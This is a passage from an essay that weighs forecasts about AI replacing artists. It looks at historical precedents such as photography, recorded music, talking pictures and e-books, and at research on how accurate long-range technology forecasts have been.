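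Forecasters' financial interests also matter. Russo sits on the boards of AI companies and Musk owns one, and both gave dates no more than about two years away. The surveyed researchers, who had no product to sell, gave dates ranging from about ten years away for a school essay or a pop song to more than 30 for a best-seller. The people with products were too optimistic about quality, and the researchers reacted too slowly to progress.

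These nine are also forecasts that reporters thought worth repeating, so they are probably bolder than average. We can't use them to estimate how often predictions about AI art come true.

Several of the forecasts are hard to prove wrong because their wording is vague. Critics could disagree about what counts as "watchable", "really good", "world-class" or "taken seriously". A forecast that names a measure is much easier to judge. If Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would be among the 100 artists with the highest auction sales in 2019, he would clearly have been wrong.

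The survey's best-seller question is the most specific of them because it names the *New York Times* list. Even so, perhaps nobody will know when it comes true, as the dispute over Thélyson Orélien's best-selling novel in France suggests. If a similar dispute arose over a book on that list, researchers could agree on its sales and still disagree about whether AI had written it.

### Forecasts still running

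The table lists the dated forecasts that are still open. Some come from Ferguson's essay on the AI takeover of media and from CISAC's study of musicians' income.

| Due | Forecaster | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Musk | Grok makes a full-length *Odyssey* | Capability |
| 2027 | Musk | Grok makes "really good movies" | Capability |
| 2027 | Musk | AI makes high-quality shows and games for each person in real time | Capability |
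| 2027 | Surveyed researchers | A song passes for a new one by a given artist | Capability |
| Early 2028 | Film founders Ferguson asked | One untrained person makes a film as polished as an ordinary Hollywood release | Capability |
| 2028 | Surveyed researchers | AI writes a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Capability |
| 2028 | CISAC | 24% of music creators' revenue is at risk | Displacement |
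| 2029 | Kurzweil | Many of the leading artists are machines | Both |
| Late 2030 to late 2031 | Musk | Most of what people consume is AI-generated | Displacement |
| 2036 | Ferguson | Human actors are "historical artifacts" | Displacement |
| 2049 | Surveyed researchers | AI writes a *New York Times* best-seller | Capability |

TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI will generate high-quality video games 'at scale'* (2026) reports the forecast of personal shows and games, close to what Russo imagined.

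CISAC's displacement forecast has the earliest date, 2028. Even exact royalty figures for that year won't show whether it was right, because nobody will know what musicians would have earned without AI. Ferguson's forecast is easier to refute. It will be wrong if film studios are still paying people to act in 2036, whatever AI can do by then.

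## What earlier technologies did to artists and performers

None of the firm dates for AI replacing artists has arrived yet, but the outcomes of similar forecasts about photography, recorded sound, television, e-books and computer animation are known. Nearly all the arts that were expected to become obsolete survived, but many of the people who made their living from them did badly. Few forecasters distinguished between an art's survival and its practitioners' livelihoods.

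| New technology | Forecast | The art | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography (1839) | Painting is dead | Painting changed and carried on | Portrait miniaturists lost most of their trade |
| Player pianos and records (widespread by 1906) | Amateur musicians and their teachers will disappear | People play less at home, but millions still play | Composers gained a new income |
| Talking pictures (1927) | Sound will destroy film, and theater musicians will lose their jobs | Film prospered | Thousands of theater musicians lost their jobs within about three years |
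| Home video (1970s) | The video recorder will ruin the film business | Moviegoing rose for 20 years | Studios came to earn more from video than from theaters |
| E-books (about 2010) | Printed books will be dead in five years | Print sales dipped and recovered | Authors sold both formats, while many booksellers lost their jobs |
| Computer animation (1995) | Hand-drawn features are a thing of the past | They nearly ended at big American studios but thrived in Japan | Disney cut hundreds of jobs |

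### Photography and the painters

The French painter Paul Delaroche probably never said "From today, painting is dead!", the words he is famously supposed to have cried in 1839 on seeing his first daguerreotype, an early photograph on a silvered copper plate. Farkas's *Mostantól a festészet halott* traces the remark to Gaston Tissandier's popular 1874 book on photography, published 18 years after Delaroche's death. Bann's *Photographie et reproduction gravée* (2001) calls it apocryphal and shows that Delaroche had seen and admired Daguerre's pictures by January 1839, months before the scene in Tissandier's book. Newhall's *Eighteen Thirty-Nine* (1990) quotes a letter in which Delaroche called the invention "an immense service rendered to art."

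Farkas adds that the lack of an early source doesn't prove that Delaroche never said it. If he did, he ignored his own verdict, because he finished a 27-meter mural three years later and taught several of the next generation's leading photographers. People who cite him as a failed prophet are relying on a quotation with no known early source, much like those who cite the nine feet of manure.

In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy," as Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) recount in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI and the creative industries. Painters went on to Impressionism, Cubism and abstraction. Woodbridge and O'Hare take the common view that photography pushed them there by taking over the recording of what things look like. Painting clearly survived, though nobody can know how it would have developed without the camera.

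Before photography, people who wanted a small likeness of a husband or child bought a miniature, a tiny portrait often painted on ivory. According to Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982), the artist Alfred Tidey predicted around 1845 that miniature painting would soon decline. It did, and the number of miniatures at the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London fell from more than 300 in 1830 to 33 in 1870. Photography can't account for the whole fall, since the number was already down to a little over 200, by about thirty artists, at the start of Queen Victoria's reign, shortly before Daguerre published his process.

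Miniaturists could not match photographers' speed. Henry Pollock, a daguerreotypist in Baltimore, said he made 5,500 portraits a year, while few miniaturists painted more than 100, according to the collector's blog *Miniatures and photograph* (2007).

The critic Walter Benjamin wrote in *A Short History of Photography* (1931) that most miniature painters had become professional photographers by 1840. That date must be too early, because Daguerre disclosed his method only in August 1839. Many others had to make a living by tinting black-and-white photographs, according to Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*. They used their skill with a fine brush to finish the photographs, much as Coral Hart's proofreader finishes AI-generated novels.

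Photography also created work. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that by 1861 about 33,000 people in Paris made their living from photography and photographic supplies. That is about one Parisian in fifty, so the figure probably includes everyone with any connection to the trade. Even a much smaller number would exceed the jobs that miniaturists lost, but a miniaturist in his fifties would not necessarily have got one of the new jobs.

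The damage could also take decades to appear. Reproductive engravers copied famous paintings by hand onto copper plates so that publishers could print them. Charles-Clément Bervic, one of the most admired, spent seven years on a single plate. Bann finds that this slow and expensive kind of engraving was booming in France in the 1850s, thanks largely to the publisher Goupil. The daguerreotype had appeared more than a decade earlier, and engravers seem like the first people a camera should have put out of work. Photographic printing took over most of the work later in the century.

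Miniature painting came back. Enthusiasts founded a society for it in 1896, and its annual exhibition has around 700 works, more than twice as many as the Royal Academy showed in 1830. A leading member may charge nearly £2,000 for a portrait, Lester writes. But collectors now buy miniatures because they like them, and hardly anyone buys one just to remember what someone looked like.

### Sousa and the amateurs

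In 1906 John Philip Sousa, the most popular bandleader in the United States, attacked the player piano and the phonograph in a magazine essay, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He predicted that children would stop practicing once families could hear music without effort. Amateurs would then disappear "entirely," along with many teachers, and the country band seemed to him "doomed to vanish." Eventually there would be "only the mechanical device and the professional executant."

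Sousa was right that machines would replace the family piano as the usual way to hear music at home, but he was wrong about the rest. Americans still buy more than a million guitars a year, high schools have marching bands, and people still earn a living by teaching children the violin. Thousands of the professionals he expected to survive lost their jobs to a machine within 25 years.

Sousa admitted a personal interest. Companies were selling rolls and records of his marches without paying him, and US law allowed it. According to Warfield's article (2009), the essay was part of the lobbying for a new copyright act. The article also notes that critics have called Sousa a hypocrite because his own band made many recordings. Congress passed the act in 1909. From then on, anyone could record a published song, but the manufacturer had to pay the composer two cents a copy. Sousa prospered under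 the new rule, earning royalties from the technology he had warned against.

### The theater orchestras

Silent films had live music, from a lone pianist in a small town to a full orchestra in a large city theater. After *The Jazz Singer* came out in 1927, theaters began to install sound equipment and dismiss their musicians. Within two years, most movie theater musicians were unemployed, according to *Musicians vs the Talkies*, a history by Local 802, the New York branch of the American Federation of Musicians.

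Estimates from late 1929 differ on how many musicians had lost their jobs. Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a trade paper for theater owners, reported 5,000, while the union's president, Joseph Weber, estimated 10,000, according to TIME's *Weber v. Robots*. The union had reason to guess high and the owners to guess low, and both figures date from before the layoffs ended. Most of these layoffs came before the stock market crashed that October, so the Depression doesn't explain them, though it must have made it harder for the musicians to find other work.

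Another TIME article, *Musicians' Plight*, asked whether the American musician would "soon go where the motor is supposed to have sent the horse." Musicians who played in theaters did lose that work. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, film critics complained that talking pictures were destroying the art of film. They were wrong, and the film industry was one of the few that prospered in the first years of the Depression.

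Recorded film music let a few musicians do the work of many. Suppose 1,000 theaters each employ ten musicians, for a total of 10,000 jobs. A studio orchestra of 50 can record a film's music once, and every theater can play the recording. Audiences hear better musicians than most towns could hire, and the studio's 50 musicians do well, but the other 9,950 need other work.

The musicians' union fought the layoffs, but strikes in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and other cities didn't stop them. In St. Louis, according to *Labor Troubles*, the players who remained drew weekly pay for performing about ninety seconds at each show. Their union held an outdoor concert so that the public could hear the difference between "natural" and mechanical music. The national union taxed its members 2% of their pay for a defense fund, which reached $1.5 million by the end of 1928. It spent about a third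 of that sum on newspaper advertisements, one of which showed a robot brutally plucking a harp while a muse wept.

Some of the advertisements included a coupon for joining the Music Defense League, which opposed "the elimination of Living Music from the theatre." In March 1930 the union announced that 1,785,229 people had joined, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul*. Even if the union's figure is accurate, signing a coupon took almost no effort, and the public went on buying tickets to talking pictures.

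The coupons also had little effect because theater owners, who saved money on musicians' wages, chose between an orchestra and a soundtrack for moviegoers. Anyone who preferred an orchestra could show it only by giving up the new films. Streaming services and microdrama companies make the same kind of choice for their customers today.

Musicians eventually got some compensation for the work they lost to recording. In 1942 the union, now led by James Petrillo, stopped its members from recording for the major labels. Woodbridge and O'Hare write that this dispute and a second strike in 1948 led to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still pays musicians to play live in 2026. The fund came more than a decade after the theater jobs had disappeared.

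### Television, the video recorder and the movies

In April 1982 Jack Valenti, the head of the American film studios' trade association, told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was to the film producer what the murderer known as the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. Like Sousa, he was lobbying for money, in this case a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Congress did not impose one, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could legally tape television programs to watch later.

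Valenti was wrong about how the VCR would affect the studios he represented. Americans bought about 1.2 billion movie tickets in 1982 and about 1.6 billion in 2002. By the late 1980s the studios were earning more from home video than from theaters. In 2004 Americans spent more than $20 billion on buying and renting films to watch at home, and a little over $9 billion on tickets. Ticket sales later fell to about 1.2 billion in 2019, but by then theaters were competing with streaming and large television screens rather than the VCR.

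Broadcast television had done far more harm. Between 80 and 90 million Americans went to the movies in an average week in 1946, but fewer than 20 million did by the early 1970s, although the population had grown by almost half. The move of young families to suburbs far from the downtown theaters also contributed, and attendance began to drop in 1947, when hardly anyone owned a television. Thousands of neighborhood theaters closed, and the newsreel companies shut down. Writers, actors and crews could move to television, which needed new stories every night, but theater owners and projectionists had no similar alternative.

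Cinema as an art got through all of this. The early 1970s, when attendance was lowest, gave American film *The Godfather* and *Chinatown*.

### E-books and print

In August 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted that the physical book would be dead in five years. He said he meant that digital books would become the main form and some printed ones would remain.

For two years Negroponte seemed to be right. BookScan counted a little over 700 million printed books sold in the United States in 2010 and about 590 million in 2012. Sales then recovered, passing 800 million in 2021, during the pandemic, and were still above 750 million in 2024. E-books' share of the large American publishers' general book sales leveled off at about a quarter, then fell. Someone who judged Negroponte's forecast in 2012 would have misjudged it, which is a reason to be cautious about judging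 AI forecasts from two or three years of data.

These figures miss most self-published e-books, which people buy or borrow on Amazon. Romance readers have switched to e-books much more than readers of history or picture books. Sales did collapse for one print format, the small, cheap mass-market paperbacks once common in drugstores and airports, falling from about 130 million in 2004 to about 20 million in 2024.

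Writers were mostly unaffected by whether readers chose e-books or print, because the words are the same and the author earns a royalty on either. Booksellers had more at stake. The chain Borders closed its last 400 or so stores in 2011, eliminating about 10,700 jobs. E-books were only one of the reasons, since Borders also had heavy debts and was losing sales of printed books to Amazon.

### Computers and hand-drawn animation

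Phil Tippett, a stop-motion effects artist, saw the first test of a computer-generated dinosaur for *Jurassic Park* in 1992 and said, "I think I'm extinct." Steven Spielberg put a version of the line in the film. Woodbridge and O'Hare write that Tippett was right about his technique, but his studio learned to work digitally and is still open in 2026.

*Toy Story*, the first feature made entirely with computer animation, came out in 1995. After DreamWorks' mostly hand-drawn *Sinbad* lost a fortune in 2003, Jeffrey Katzenberg said that telling traditional stories with traditional animation was probably a thing of the past. He was nearly right about his own industry. About 250 people lost their jobs when Disney closed its Florida animation studio in 2004, and the company has released only two hand-drawn features in theaters since that year, the last in 2011. Some of the studio's artists retrained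 on computers, but others had spent twenty years learning a kind of drawing that no large American studio would now pay for.

Hand-drawn features survived in Japan after *Toy Story*, although Woodbridge and O'Hare list them among the crafts that died. *Demon Slayer: Mugen Train*, which put hand-drawn characters in computer-generated settings, earned about 40 billion yen in 2020 and 2021 and became the highest-grossing film ever released in Japanese theaters. Hayao Miyazaki's *The Boy and the Heron* won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2024. Studios in both countries could buy the same technology, so it can't by itself explain why American studios gave up drawing. Japanese studios had an audience raised on drawn comics, and drawing cost them less.

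Hand-drawn animation was cheaper in Japan partly because studios paid animators so little. Beginners who drew the frames between the main poses earned an average of about 1.1 million yen a year, then roughly $10,000, according to a survey that the Japan Animation Creators Association published in 2015. Animators kept drawing, but from the late 1990s software took over the job of painters, who had colored each drawing on a transparent sheet called a cel. The long-running series *Sazae-san* was the last on television to stop using cels, in 2013.

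### Why the arts outlasted the jobs

Forecasts that an art would die failed partly because they are easy to refute, since an art dies only if nearly everyone stops making it. Miniature painting lost about nine-tenths of its place at the Royal Academy, but people still practice it. Workers lose their living as soon as too few people pay them, which can happen while their art is flourishing. Theater musicians lost theirs during what were then the film industry's most profitable years.

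The forecasts about workers that came true, Tidey's and the musicians' union's, came from people who repeatedly sold the same service to customers who mostly didn't ask for them by name. The forecasts that failed worst, Valenti's and to some extent Sousa's, came from people who owned works that the new machine copied. A recording of a Sousa march replaced a band in a park, but it still used his composition, and after Congress acted he earned two cents per copy. Machines that copy works tend to help the owners of the originals, provided that the law or the market makes somebody pay, and to hurt people whose job was to perform those works anew each time.

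By that rule, writers and composers should have done well out of AI. But a generated novel usually reproduces nobody's text, so there is no original to collect two cents on. Woodbridge and O'Hare suggest a levy on the output of generative systems, modeled on Petrillo's fund. The levy would pay creators as a group instead of tracing each song to its sources. Petrillo could get his fund because the record companies needed his members for new recordings. A novelist who refuses to write has much less power over a company that has already trained its system.

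Six famous cases can't show how often any of this happens. Woodbridge and O'Hare claim a wider pattern, in which some twenty technologies since 1839 all went through ridicule, moral panic, professional alarm, a legal or union counterattack and then a settlement. But the settlement can be the death of a craft, a tax that compensates its workers, or peaceful coexistence, so the pattern fits almost anything. They reject the simplistic argument that artists were always wrong to resist.

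### Whether generative systems are different

Records, soundtracks, broadcasts, videotapes and e-books all deliver something a person has made, so the businesses behind them still need people to write the books and sing the songs. A generative system also depends on human work for its training, but once trained it can produce a new song without a singer or a songwriter. The survival of music after the phonograph is therefore weak evidence about what will happen now.

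Computer animation produced new pictures, but only with large crews of artists. Synthesizers and drum machines came closer to doing without people. A composer could use them to make a new recording without hiring any players, though a person still had to write the drum part. In 1982 Britain's Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers.

Photography is the best precedent for generative AI. In his first announcement, Daguerre promised that people "without any notion of drawing" could take detailed views in a few minutes. Photography produced new pictures without painters and competed directly for their most dependable work. Painting survived and arguably became more inventive.

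The reply shows that a machine can make new works in competition with an art without ending it. It is less reassuring about income, given what happened to the miniaturists. A camera also needs a person at the scene for every picture, while one person can ask a generative system for 5,500 portraits in an afternoon. Pollock's 5,500 likenesses meant about 18 sittings every working day, so the photography trade had to hire more people as it grew, and many former painters could join it.

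A camera was also limited to what stood in front of it. Painters could leave likenesses to photographers and turn to imagined scenes, visible brushstrokes and color, which early photographs couldn't record. A generative system can imitate an Impressionist painting as easily as a photograph, so artists who want to do what it can't have to make something it has no examples of. Anyone who finds such a style may have it to themselves only until they have published enough for somebody to train a model on. In the fifty-author test, imitating an author typically cost $81.

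## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

We can't tell from six famous technologies how often forecasts come true. A few researchers have tried to measure this by scoring large numbers of *resolved forecasts*, those whose deadline has passed or whose event has already happened. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to 76%. The studies covered different forecasters and also defined a correct forecast differently, which matters to anyone who wants a base rate for predictions about AI and art.

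### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Human hibernation lasting months and mining with nuclear explosives received the worst ratings.

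Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. It's harder to say whether getting 45% right is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, against less than half in every other field (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). He suggested this was because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about the book. Someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have greatly overestimated advances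 in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated only those in electronics.

### Getting the year right

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14% of longer ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when.

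The rule allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years and a two-year forecast by only about seven months. A forecast can also fail because the event came too early. AI researchers' 2016 forecast that a machine would write good school essays by 2026 just passes, since chatbots could do it in 2023. Joe Russo's two-year forecast of an AI movie fails if any feature-length film counts, because the first one came nine months early.

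Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The researchers judged 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could check 435 of them. About 35% were right, with 37% right for technology and 18% for the economy.

In this study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were right 36% of the time, about the same as ten-year forecasts, at 34%. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, had picked the reports partly for their analytical rigor, which may be why their longer forecasts did better than those in the earlier study.

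Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so the 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general. When the events in the expert forecasts did happen, they came about six years earlier than predicted, on average, so RAND's experts weren't simply too optimistic.

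### Military technology

Forecasts of weapons and other military equipment have scored best. Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right, and the average was 0.76. Information technology did better, as on the 1967 list, with forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaging 0.65.

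The scoring was more lenient than the 30% rule. A forecast counted as fully right if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or begun to use one, even experimentally. A device that arrived ten years early still counted. Kott and Perconti also excluded predictions too vague to score. Perconti directed the Army Research Laboratory and Kott was its chief scientist, so their conclusion that such forecasts can help managers decide what research to fund was convenient for their laboratory.

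Some of the 81 forecasts contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air. Such a pair pulls the average score toward one half, whichever source was right. None of these studies counted inventions that nobody predicted, so missing the internet altogether would not lower a forecaster's score.

### Whether past futurists did "fine"

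The sharpest disagreement over how to score forecasts is between Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Dan Luu. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) by citing the forecasting records of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

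The firm Arb Research searched their nonfiction for predictions and marked each one as correct, as incorrect, or as ambiguous or a near miss. The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. In the last column, ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
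|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better on predictions purely about what technology could do, scoring 73%, 51% and 41% respectively. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive because many of his correct predictions weren't obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov said that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

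Luu (2022) read predictions literally and found much lower accuracy rates for well-known futurists: 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86%, and Luu checked that figure against the list of predictions they cited.

Karnofsky and Luu drew very different conclusions from the same ratings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Volunteers rated 105 of the predictions on a five-step scale from true to false. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true," and Karnofsky reports that predictions rated false or weakly false outnumbered those rated true or weakly true by almost three to one. He still calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine." Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only three of the 105 close to "true."

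Luu counts near misses as misses, and he argues that some of the science fiction writers' "correct" predictions weren't predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make sports less interesting. He also objects that Karnofsky's choices all push the score upward. That criticism is fair, but the literal scores are also biased, since many futurists become well known by making extreme claims. Luu admits that he picked the more accurate forecasters in his essay, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50%, from memory.

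The better method depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone placing a bet needs the literal score, but an illustrator deciding whether to learn a second trade would want to know about a forecast that turned out half right or five years late.

### Recent forecasts of AI

These studies all cover forecasts made before generative AI. Since 2021, forecasters who tried to predict how fast AI would improve have mostly been too cautious. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI systems' scores on several standard tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best system to get about 13% right by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. The best system reached 50% in mid-2022, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one. (On a test of resistance to images altered to fool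 the software, progress was slower than they expected.)

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But when the institute scored the tournament's early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI on other tests too.

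People with AI products to sell have tended instead to predict advances too early, as Musk's and Russo's film dates suggest. The forecasts that proved too cautious were about scores on fixed tests, where results are indisputable and don't depend on customers' tastes. Their errors are a good reason to distrust a prediction that AI won't write a decent novel for 30 years, but a much weaker reason to expect readers to buy an AI-written novel.

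### Vague claims

Scorers have to decide what old predictions meant. In 1964, RAND experts forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* raises the question of what accuracy would count as reliable. RAND's forecast of a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984 puzzled the scorers because armies had used the bazooka since 1942. Mullins reports that about 41% of the forecasts checked needed at least moderate interpretation.

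Albright's judges easily agreed on whether the forecast about satellite broadcasts had come true, but they disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit." Many forecasts about art are just as vague, such as Musk's prediction of a "watchable" AI-made movie.

### A working machine and a popular one

Mullins distinguishes forecasts that a technology will exist from forecasts that it will be commonplace, giving the example of flying cars, which existed by 2010 but were not common. Kott and Perconti deliberately scored only the first kind, because they thought the use of a weapon depends on wars and politics as well as on the technology. Their 76% score therefore doesn't measure how well adoption was forecast. Kay similarly notes that the automated grocery stores on the 1967 list are technically feasible, "but we don't want them."

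The best evidence on this difference comes from an older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, possibly because engineers know their machines better than they know the public. Expertise hardly helped, which counts against Luu's view that deep knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones.

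Even good odds at each step can leave a displacement forecast unlikely:

*chance of displacement = chance the machine works × chance people adopt it × chance it then takes the makers' living*

Suppose 80% of forecasts that a machine will work come true, people adopt half of the machines that work, and half of those adopted put most of the previous makers out of business. Forecasts of displacement would then come true 20% of the time. Both halves are guesses, but any plausible numbers would give a result below 80%.

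### Which forecasts people remember

Open Philanthropy observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with supporters citing predictions that now look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing ones.

Imagine a person who can think of ten old forecasts about machines, eight of which failed. She might conclude that 80% of such forecasts fail. But suppose that people are four times as likely to remember a failure as a success. Each success she remembers then stands for four times as many forecasts as each failure does, so the successes need four times the weight:

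*true failure rate = 8 ÷ (8 + 2 × 4) = 8 ÷ 16 = one half*

If 50 of 100 forecasts fail, and people remember 40% of the failures and 10% of the successes, they remember 20 failures and 5 successes. Failures then make up 80% of the forecasts they remember.

Nobody has measured how much better people remember failures than successes. If people are twice as likely to remember a failure, the failure rate in the example is 67%, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 29%. Some remembered failures, such as the horse-manure story, were never forecasts. Memory can also favor successes, because futurists and their publishers advertise them. The scored samples are more useful than either kind of anecdote because the scorers tried to collect every prediction in a given source.

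### Choosing the comparison group

The table matches forecasts about AI and art with the groups of past forecasts they most resemble.

| Past forecasts | Share right | Similar forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications, on the 1967 list | About 80% | AI will write a song good enough for the Top 40 |
| Military information technology, for 2020 | 87% (average mark) | AI will generate a convincing film scene |
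| Technology in general, scored on its date | 37% | One untrained person will make a polished feature film by early 2028 |
| The economy, scored on its date | 18% | Musicians will lose a quarter of their royalties by 2028 |

The prediction that human creative work will become obsolete can mean that machines will match human quality, or that novelists and actors will lose their audience or their living. The first claim is best compared with the computer forecasts at the top of the table, which have a good record. The second is best compared with the forecasts at the bottom, about what technology does to people and markets. Wise's results suggest that these are less accurate than forecasts about machines, though none of the samples consists of predictions that a machine would displace a trade. Even the closest match, the economic forecasts in the bottom row, is a loose one because those forecasts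 were mostly about things like national output.

It seems reasonable to give a dated displacement forecast a starting probability of about 20% to 40%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will replace most novelists by 2036 should therefore be much less confident. They are as sure as Kahn and Wiener were, about a kind of claim that is harder to get right. The record also doesn't justify dismissing the forecast on the grounds that such predictions always fail, since a fifth to a third of them or more came true.

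The starting estimate should carry less weight as direct evidence comes in. One can update it with the odds used for the blind tests:

*new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the forecast is right*

Suppose a fall in self-published novelists' earnings per book is twice as likely if displacement is coming as if it isn't. After seeing that fall, a person who had put the chance of displacement at 18% would raise it to 31%, and one who had put it at 37% would raise it to 54%. Stronger evidence would bring them closer together. If the fall were 20 times as likely, they would be at 81% and 92%.

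How much weight old forecasts deserve therefore depends on the trade. In stock images, Goldberg and Lam measured a 28% fall in sales of human-made pictures where the marketplace allowed AI ones, so old forecasts about other machines add little. For film actors there is hardly any direct evidence of lost audiences yet, so an estimate has to rest mostly on the base rate. The probability assigned to Ferguson's prediction that they will be "historical artifacts" within a decade should start below the 20% base rate, because it requires nearly all of them to disappear in that time.
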